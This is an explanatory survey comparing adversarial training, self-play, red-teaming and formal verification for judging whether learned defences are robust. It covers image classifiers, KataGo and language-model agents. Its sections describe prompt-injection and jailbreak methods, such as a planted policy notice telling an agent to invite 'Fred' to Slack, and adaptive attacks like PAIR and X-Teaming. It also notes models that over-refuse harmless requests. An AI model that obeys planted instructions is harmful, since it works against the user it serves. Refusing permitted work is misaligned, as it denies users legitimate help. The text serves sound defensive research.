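# Evaluating the robustness of learned defences: self-play, red-teaming and formal verification compared

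## What is a learned defence, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A learned defence is a trained model, or a trained part of a larger system, meant to behave correctly while someone tries to make it fail. A spam filter is one example, since spammers keep rewording their messages to get past it. Such a model's behaviour comes from its training, and its developers cannot tell from its millions of learned numbers how it will respond to an input nobody has tried. Four practices supply most of the evidence they need. In adversarial training, developers train the model on attacks against it. In self-play, an attacker and a defender learn against each other. In red-teaming, people or automated agents make an organised attempt to break the system. These three practices search for failures and can show that a defence fails. The fourth, formal verification, uses mathematical proof to establish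 that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Only such a proof can show that a defence cannot fail, and only under the conditions the proof covers.

Evidence that learned defences are robust has often been poor. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that later work quickly showed most proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences for language models. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of these defences, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Part of the problem is that "robust" has no clear meaning unless a paper specifies what the defence is robust against.

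### Three defences under attack

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. An attacker can often make it return the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Much of the testing uses two small public datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes).

A language-model agent reads e-mails, web pages and documents and uses tools to act on them for a user. Some of that text comes from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. Nasr and colleagues succeeded with an injection written as an access-policy notice requiring the agent to invite "Fred" to the company's Slack workspace before continuing with the user's request. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who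 words a request so that the model produces something its developers trained it to refuse.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and in 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. Using only legal moves, this adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to most human amateurs.

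### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker may do and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker could simply overwrite the model's weights. They divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) splits capabilities into the constraints on what an attacker may change and the computing effort an attack takes, making four parts in all.

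| | Image classifier | Language-model agent | Go program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | The pixels, within a small limit | The untrusted text that the agent reads | Only the attacker's own moves, all of them legal |
| What the attacker knows | Usually everything, including the weights (white-box access) | Anything from the weights to the agent's replies alone (black-box access) | The network's output on any position, but not its weights (gray-box access) |
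| What the attacker can spend | Computing time per picture | Queries, computing time, hours of human work | Computing time in training and look-ahead search in play |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | The agent carries out the planted instruction | A win under the rules in force |

Changing any row changes the score, even though the model stays the same. CNN-A-Adv, a small CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, illustrates the first row. If the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale, attacks leave 50% of the test pictures correctly labelled, according to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025). In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead limit the overall size of the change, measured as straight-line distance,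 to 32/255, and their attacks leave 63.5% correctly labelled for what appears to be the same network.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the working rule in security, the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret that is easy to replace, such as a cryptographic key, but not the design. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the design to create or tune attacks against the particular defence under test. A static attack set is a fixed collection written before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on two defences that restructure an agent's prompt to keep it on the user's task. Static attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive search had success rates above 95% against both defences. The adaptive attacker also put in much more effort, so the comparison does not show how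 much of the increase came from knowing the defence.

Wang and colleagues show the effect of an attacker's effort more clearly. They tested one adversary against KataGo, which examined eight positions per move. The adversary won 15% of games when it planned its moves using an approximation of KataGo's replies, and 88% when it simulated those replies in full, which took roughly eight times as much computation.

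Whether a defence failed at all can depend on the success criterion. That same adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by leading KataGo to pass too early, then passing in turn to end the game. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo was configured to use, KataGo got no points for a large area in which the adversary had left some stranded stones. Two human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would then usually have won. To address this objection, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary. It won all 1,048 of its games against the no-search version by capturing a large group of stones, so KataGo would have lost under human scoring as well.

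It is harder to tell whether an attack on an agent or a chatbot has succeeded, because a judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, has to decide from the output whether the attack achieved its goal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that the judge marks as successes for the attacker. A lenient judge inflates the ASR, and an attacker who optimises against the judge's score may fool the judge instead of the defence. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked every reported success by hand.

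An ASR on its own therefore carries little information. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, rules out comparing success rates directly across threat models or objectives. A hidden trigger that makes a robot perform the attacker's chosen action poses a different risk from a sticker that merely makes it fumble its task, whatever their success rates. Attackers must also keep to the defence's threat model. If a defence claims to resist changes up to a certain overall size, Carlini and colleagues insist that a successful attack using a different kind of change is worth publishing but does not refute the claim.

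Critics fairly complain that the threat models easiest to write down are also the least realistic. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that vision research mostly restricts attackers to small, mathematically bounded pixel changes, whereas real cameras also encounter rain, fog and man-made alterations to the scene. Carlini and colleagues accept this but defend the practice. They argue that resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to realistic ones, but a model that fails the easy, well-defined test will almost certainly fail the hard one. This argument supports using the pixel test to reject defences, but gives much less reason to trust a defence that passes.

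### Robustness as the worst case

Ordinary accuracy is an average over inputs as they happen to come. Robustness replaces each input by the worst version of it that the threat model allows. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, for a model $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $L$ that grows with the error, the quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

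Here $D$ measures how far the altered input $x'$ lies from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. The inner maximum is the attacker's best result on one input, and the outer expectation averages those results over the data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expression gives the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels under at least one allowed change. One minus that share is the robust accuracy, the proportion of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change.

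The same form fits the agent, with the maximum taken over every text that the attacker could plant. In Go, the maximum is taken over opponents. The strategy that does best against one fixed player is the best response to that player, and a player's exploitability is how much more the best response earns against it than perfect play earns against itself. Suppose a win counts 1, a loss counts 0, and the players alternate colours. Perfect play then earns 0.5 on average against itself, so if an opponent wins 97% of games against a player, that player's exploitability is at least 0.47. It could be higher, because a better opponent might exist. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, and no one can compute the true best response.

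Robustness is hard to measure because it depends on the maximum. A tester can estimate an average by drawing a few hundred or a thousand random inputs and taking the mean, but random draws are almost useless for finding a maximum. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure.

An asymmetry comes with it. To show that a classifier is not robust on some picture, one altered picture with the wrong label is enough, and anyone can check it by running the model once. To show that the classifier is robust there, one has to rule out every allowed alteration. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, make the same distinction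 for testing and proof: a test checks one specific input, while verification establishes a property $\psi$ of the output for the whole allowed set $\mathcal{X}$,

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}:\; \psi(f(x)).$$

A failed attack therefore doesn't show that a defence is robust. After KataGo's developer added positions from the published attack to the program's training, the original adversary's win rate fell to 0%. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) raised the adversary's win rate to 92% by training it further against the updated program.

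Researchers disagree about whether to call a defence "robust" when it can be broken, but only with a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker ample computing power and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Tseng and colleagues study Go, where perfect play is out of reach and every program must therefore have some weakness, so they accept graded standards. They want a Go program to avoid game-losing blunders no human would make, to force an attacker to use a lot of computing power to train an adversary, and to overcome its weak spots when given more time to compute. For a deployed system the graded view seems more useful, provided that the tester states what resources an attack requires. Even then, the resources needed for the least demanding known attack are only an upper limit on what the next attacker will need.

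### Bounding robust accuracy from two sides

A network's exact robust accuracy usually takes too much computation to find, but attacks and proofs can bound it from above and below. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the upper bound, which is the network's accuracy under attack. This is at least as high as the true robust accuracy because an attack may miss some of the breakable inputs. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) adds the lower bound, which is the share of inputs for which a proof of robustness exists.

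Suppose that a classifier faces 1,000 test pictures under one fixed threat model. An attack breaks 380 of them, including any that the classifier mislabels with no change at all. Separately, a verifier (a program that looks for proofs) proves that 450 of the others keep their correct label under every allowed change. Then

$$\frac{450}{1000} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1000-380}{1000},$$

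that is, between 45% and 62%. The remaining 170 pictures are undecided. Nobody has broken them and nobody has proved them safe, and the midpoint of 53.5% has no special claim to be the answer. A stronger attack may move some of the 170 into the broken pile, and a better verifier may move others into the proved one. No picture may sit in both. If one does, either the attack went outside the threat model or the verifier is unsound, meaning that it declares things proved which are false. The bracket also holds only for these 1,000 pictures; for new pictures from the same source, ordinary sampling error adds about three percentage points on either side.

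Published brackets vary a great deal in width. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) reduced one to zero width for an MNIST classifier by finding an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test samples and proving the classifier robust on the rest. In the table below, the two rows with a limit of 2/255 per pixel come from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, and the last row comes from Chiu and colleagues.

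| Network and allowed change | Proved robust | Not broken by attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 45% | 62% | 17 points |
| MNIST classifier, each pixel by up to 0.1 | 95.62% | 95.62% | none |
| CNN-A-Adv, each pixel by up to 2/255 | 49.0% | 50.0% | 1 point |
| CNN-B-Adv, each pixel by up to 2/255 | 54.5% | 65.0% | 10.5 points |
| CNN-A-Adv, overall change up to 32/255 | 49% | 63.5% | 14.5 points |

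The two rows for CNN-A-Adv have the same proved figure, 49%, but differ in how many pictures remain unsettled. Almost none remain under the pixel-by-pixel limit, compared with one in seven under the overall limit. Until recently, far more were unsettled under the overall limit. In Chiu and colleagues' comparison, the verifier that had nearly closed the pixel-by-pixel bracket could prove only 13.5% there. Better proof methods alone raised that figure to 49%, with no change to the network.

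In the worked example, a red team tries to add to the 380 broken pictures, while verification is used to add to the 450 proved ones. Adversarial training and self-play come earlier, because both change the classifier. Each produces new weights, and proofs about the old weights do not carry over, so the counting starts again from zero. The attackers that self-play produces can also be used as testers afterwards. Like a red team, they can lower the 62% by breaking more pictures, but failing to break a picture does not raise the 45%.

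## What does adversarial training do, and what do its scores show?

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on the training pictures as they come. Adversarial training first alters each picture to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

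$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the change to the picture, and the condition under the maximum means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The expectation is the worst-case loss from the previous section. The attacker looks for the change that maximises the loss, while the defender looks for weights that make that maximum as small as possible. If training could push the worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so developers approximate it with an attack, and the result depends on how good that attack is.

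### One training step

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, they let each pixel's brightness change by up to 8 units on the 0–255 scale and took seven steps of 2 units each.

Take a pixel with brightness 100, which the attacker may set anywhere from 92 to 108. PGD begins by moving every pixel to a random value within its range, say 103 for this one. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and moves every pixel 2 units in the harmful direction. If brightening does the harm, this pixel goes to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, outside the range, so the projection puts it back to 108. In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection,

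$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big).$$

After the seventh step, the developer updates the weights on the altered picture, paired with its correct label. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this update because, at a true maximum of the inner problem, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights can also be used to lower the worst-case loss. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. When the same picture is used again, the weights have changed, and PGD attacks it from a new random start.

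With the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10, each iteration of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training iteration, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Adversarial training also needs a larger network. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, small networks that learned the ordinary task well gave every picture the same label when trained with PGD.

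### Why a weak attack is not enough

The substitute for PGD that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Suppose the loss depends on a single number, which the attacker can shift by up to 8 in either direction, and the gradient at the starting point is positive. FGSM then jumps to +8. Training can lower the loss there either by making the network correct everywhere between −8 and +8, or by bending the loss curve so that it peaks at +4 and drops again by +8. The training loss looks equally good in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who moves in steps of 2 will reach the peak.

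When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large allowed changes, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. With small allowed changes, the loss is nearly linear, so FGSM's single step lands near where PGD would, and training on FGSM examples is reasonable.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports more recent figures that fit that account. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, a noise-assisted one-step method reached 22.68% accuracy under attack at a limit of 8/255, slightly below the 23.78% of ten-step training. At 32/255, the one-step method fell to 0.00%, while ten-step training kept 4.13%. A correction designed to prevent this collapse brought one-step training back to 3.46%, which suggests that an inner attack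 requiring little compute can still be workable if training is monitored for collapse.

A different weakness of attacks computed in advance is that they target another network. Mądry and colleagues' scores for their CIFAR-10 network show how much this matters.

| Attack on the trained CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
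| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Seven steps of PGD against the robust network lowered its accuracy by 37 points. Images made by running the same attack on an ordinary copy of the network lowered the robust network's accuracy by little more than one point. A partly hardened network would learn almost nothing more from a fixed set of such images, so the attack has to be recomputed as the weights change.

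Even PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. To see how much it might be missing, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Later testing supports the conjecture for their own kind of network. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model under their paper that scores 44.04% against a much stronger set of attacks, less than two points below the 20-step figure in the table.

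### Gradient masking and a run of broken evaluations

Other defences held up much worse over time. Many of them scored well because of gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find the adversarial examples, although they still exist. A developer can mask gradients by accident. Rounding pixel values, adding noise or inserting a step with no useful derivative will all stop plain PGD.

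Sometimes arithmetic is enough to find the error. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against FGSM with pixel changes of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly 70% of the time.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, which the paper calls "obfuscated gradients". New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. If a defence has a step without a useful derivative, the attacker runs the defence unchanged but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence is randomised, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

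These techniques were public from then on, and later developers did try to attack their own defences adaptively. But in 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more published defences, most of which had already undergone some adaptive testing. The developers had the right idea, but their attacks were too weak. This is harder to fix than ignorance of adaptive attacks, because there is no standard method for tailoring an attack to a new defence.

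### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A partial remedy was to give everyone the same strong attack. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks in turn, and a picture counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and tries to produce any wrong label;
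- a second version, with a different loss, that aims at particular wrong labels;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradient at all.

The settings are fixed, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing them badly, and Square Attack provides some insurance against masked gradients.

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on published models and ranks them. Its maintainers accept that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each model, are valuable, but argue that they take too long and cannot be standardised. Instead, they exclude the designs that most often defeat gradient attacks without adding any robustness, such as randomised models. If an adaptive attack lowers a listed model's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the "best known" robust accuracy.

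Four defences at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, published in 2019 and 2020, correctly label between 89% and 94% of ordinary pictures but only between 0% and 1.35% of attacked ones. A network with no defence labels 0% of attacked pictures correctly.

As of April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first with a score of 73.71%. They trained it with ten-step PGD on 300 million synthetic images. The second-ranked entry is the same network with an added component called MeanSparse, which replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. The modified version would rank first if the ranking used only AutoAttack results.

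| Dataset and model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, leading network | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, same network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to add about two points in both pairs, but an attack that substitutes a smooth function for the added component eliminates the gain and leaves the model slightly worse than it was without MeanSparse. RobustBench ranks models by the last column. Other entries lost more to tailored attacks. A defence built on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reused adversarial images computed on its underlying network, and one with an unusual activation function fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack is therefore reliable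 for plain adversarially trained networks, but much less reliable for networks with added components.

ImageNet is a collection of ordinary photographs in a thousand classes, and researchers usually test on it with a limit of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a leading RobustBench score of 62.12% under AutoAttack. This is another MeanSparse model, and if a tailored attack reduces its score as much as it did the others', the true figure is two or three points lower. Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher score of 71.0% under AutoAttack for a very large model trained on about a billion images.

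Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled. Mądry and colleagues' method scored 44% on CIFAR-10, and larger networks and more data raised that to just under 74% over seven years, but Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), however, reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. The model is randomised, which makes it ineligible for RobustBench, and the score comes from its developers' own tests, in which AutoAttack averaged gradients over 20 random draws. The score may hold up, but given the record of such defences, it would be unwise to count it before outsiders have attacked the model.

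Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures, and Bunzel complains that papers seldom report by how much. The leading robust ImageNet model labels 78.80% of them correctly, against 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture, but when Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary network of the same architecture, the robust models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average.

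### Changes the training did not cover

The training objective covers only changes within its limit $\epsilon$, under its own way of measuring change. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, lost accuracy sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that limit. Rotating a picture slightly, or shifting it by a couple of pixels, can alter individual pixels by far more than 8/255 wherever there is an edge, so the result can lie outside the training region even though a person would hardly notice the change.

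Training against one kind of limit gives some resistance to attacks under others. The billion-image model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* trained only against per-pixel limits, yet it beat earlier records by about 14 points when the limit applied to the straight-line size of the change and by about 13 when it applied to the sum of all pixel changes. These gains are relative to other models, and a model can set a record under an unfamiliar limit while still doing much worse than under the one it trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten RobustBench models lose an average of 23.5 points when the attacker can use the worst of several kinds of limit. A drop is expected, but the exact figure deserves only modest trust because the paper's "top ten" does not match the actual leaderboard.

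Another test does not start from an original picture. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched the human choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other people matched it about 86% of the time.

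The first of those figures is less bad than it sounds. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so their average agreement must be 50%. The figure shows only that none of the four was clearly better than its rivals. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. They resist small changes to photographs but still distinguish lions from golden retrievers differently from people.

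### Language models

PGD requires inputs that can be changed by small amounts, which text does not allow. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car" for a gradient step to reach. Developers who want to train a model against jailbreaks or prompt injections therefore have two main options.

One approach is to attack in text. A search program or another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, keeping changes that bring the model closer to the forbidden answer. The resulting attacks are real inputs that a user could type. But each one may take hundreds of runs of the model, compared with about ten for PGD on a picture, so generating new attacks at every training step is rarely practical. Reusing old attacks takes less compute but has the same weakness as using precomputed pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues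 note that researchers were already discussing whether hardening large models through adversarial training might be futile, given how much compute it takes to make even a CIFAR-10 classifier moderately robust.

The alternative is to attack the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes from the text on the way to an answer. Those are continuous, so PGD works on them. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at some layer, $g_\theta$ for the rest of the model, and $y$ for the response the developer wants, such as a refusal. Latent adversarial training then solves

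$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

Latent adversarial training uses Mądry and colleagues' objective but perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input. It takes little compute and can train away a bad behaviour even when nobody has found a prompt that triggers it.

In latent training, $\epsilon$ no longer describes anything an attacker does. Many of the altered activations don't correspond to any text, so part of the training goes towards resisting attacks that can't happen. Meanwhile, a cleverly worded prompt may move the activations much further than $\epsilon$, which the training doesn't cover. The region used in latent training is only a stand-in for the one in the threat model, whereas for images the two are the same. A good score against activation attacks therefore gives neither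 an upper nor a lower bound on the success rate of text attacks. Evaluators have to run text attacks separately, with an attacker who adapts. When Nasr and colleagues did so in 2025, the defences they broke included models trained to resist attacks.

Adversarial training can make language models refuse harmless requests as well as attacks. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and training that rewards only refusal pushes models towards this. Developers counter it by adding harmless requests with normal answers to the training data. The most important are requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. Attack success rates need to be published with the refusal rate on such requests, just as robust accuracy needs to be published with ordinary accuracy. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the model got better at recognising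 attacks or just more reluctant to answer.

### Reading a robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can rise from 73.71% but will level off near 90%, however much computing power is used. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. People also labelled only about 90% of pictures correctly when shown those that AutoAttack had produced against the team's best network. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed the content so that the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but it suggests that some of the failures counted in every CIFAR-10 score are due to the threat model, which is based on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows.

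The larger uncertainty is how far a better attack could lower the 73.71%, which is only an upper limit on accuracy under pixel changes of at most 8/255. For comparison, RobustBench also lists a small network trained for provable bounds. It labels only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly, and AutoAttack lowers that to 32.64%. Its developers have proved a lower limit of 32.24%, so a better attack could reduce the score by at most another 0.4 percentage points.

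## How does self-play between an attacker and a defender work?

For language models, searching for new attacks at every training step takes too much computation. Self-play replaces the search with an attacker model that learns which prompts work and can write a new one in a single run. The defender trains on those prompts at the same time, so the attacks keep changing as the defence improves. Unlike the two players in KataGo's self-play, the attacker and defender have different tasks, so developers must decide what to reward in each.

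*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of this kind called Self-RedTeam. A single language model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

A round starts with a seed prompt, a plainly worded request from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Half the seeds are harmful, and the other half are harmless requests that resemble them. For example, a harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, while a harmless one might ask for a program that reads public government files.

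In the attacker's role, the model reasons privately and then rewrites the seed as a new prompt. The rewrite should disguise a harmful seed while keeping its intent, or make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender sees only the new prompt. It is the same model with the defender's instructions, and it also reasons privately before replying.

A separate model, WildGuard-7B, acts as the judge. It gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. These labels determine the rewards of the defender $D$ and the attacker $A$:

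$$R_D = r_{\text{harm}}\,h + r_{\text{refusal}}\,c, \qquad R_A = -R_D$$

Here $h$ is +1 for a harmless reply and −1 for a harmful one. The factor $c$ is +1 if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and −1 if it does the opposite. The two constants set how much each part counts. If both are 1, the main outcomes are worth the following.

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
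|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that does not refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The harmless seeds discourage blanket refusal, which would earn the maximum of +2 in every round if every prompt were harmful. With half the prompts harmless, blanket refusal earns only 1 on average, while a defender that tells the two kinds apart still earns 2. Harmless seeds also give the attacker a second way to gain, by provoking a needless refusal.

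Two more reward terms lie outside this contest. Both roles gain or lose a fixed amount depending on whether they keep their private reasoning and public text in the required format. The attacker also gains if the judge's label for its rewrite matches the seed's label, and loses if it doesn't. Without this second term, the attacker could turn harmless seeds into harmful requests, and the defender would rarely practise on harmless ones. As a further safeguard, Liu and colleagues send half the seeds of each kind to the defender unaltered.

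The last step updates the model by reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below. Because both roles share one set of weights but have opposed rewards, Liu and colleagues compute a separate average for each role. Suppose the attacker wins one round in four, with rewards of +2, −2, −2 and −2. Its average is −1, so the winning attack is 3 points above average and each losing attack is only 1 point below. The defender's average is +1, and its one failure is 3 points below that. In both roles, the update therefore concentrates on the round the defender lost. With a single average of 0 for both roles, all eight outputs would count equally. A small penalty also limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The updated model then plays both roles in the next batch.

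Training on the game alone makes the model worse at ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues mix in 30,000 everyday examples with answers written by the original model.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26,000 seed prompts. Three were sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, one was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one was a copy of that Llama model with its safety training removed. Each run took about two to four hours on four graphics processors.

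For comparison, other defenders were trained by the same kind of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns are attack success rates on existing collections of disguised harmful prompts. The fourth is the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answers, and the last is how often a judge prefers its ordinary answers to those of GPT-4o.

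| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts, with everyday examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with everyday examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play alone | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |

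Self-play halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, clearly outperforming training on fixed prompts. Including the everyday examples lost some of that safety gain but made the model much better at conversation.

Self-play's advantage over fixed prompts is less general than the WildJailbreak column suggests. The seeds also came from WildJailbreak, although from a different part of the collection than the test prompts. On DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks shared online, the self-play defender did slightly worse than the fixed-prompt defender in all four models that still had their safety training. On HarmBench, it did better in two of the four and slightly worse in the other two. The fixed-prompt defenders also appear to have trained only on the plainly worded seeds. If so, part of self-play's advantage may come from training on disguised prompts rather than from the attacker's continued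 learning.

During training, the fixed-prompt defender looked better than the self-play defender. It quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its training prompts and was right more often about when to refuse. Liu and colleagues attribute this lead to overfitting, because the self-play defender did better on most of the disguised prompts that were not used in training either defender.

Attackers also overfit when the defender never changes. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks came to rely on embedding the request in a detailed story. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of attacks. Self-play produces more variety because the defender soon learns to resist any tactic the attacker repeats.

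They then tried attacks that adapt to the defender's replies or scores. PAIR, in which another language model keeps refining a prompt, succeeded 21.8% of the time against the original 14B model and 10.8% against the self-play version. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. That test used 50 harmful behaviours, so the drop amounts to five behaviours and could be partly due to chance. Each round of Self-RedTeam consists of one prompt and one reply, so the defender had no practice against an attacker that approaches its goal gradually. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses this gap by training both sides on whole conversations and rewarding them after each turn.

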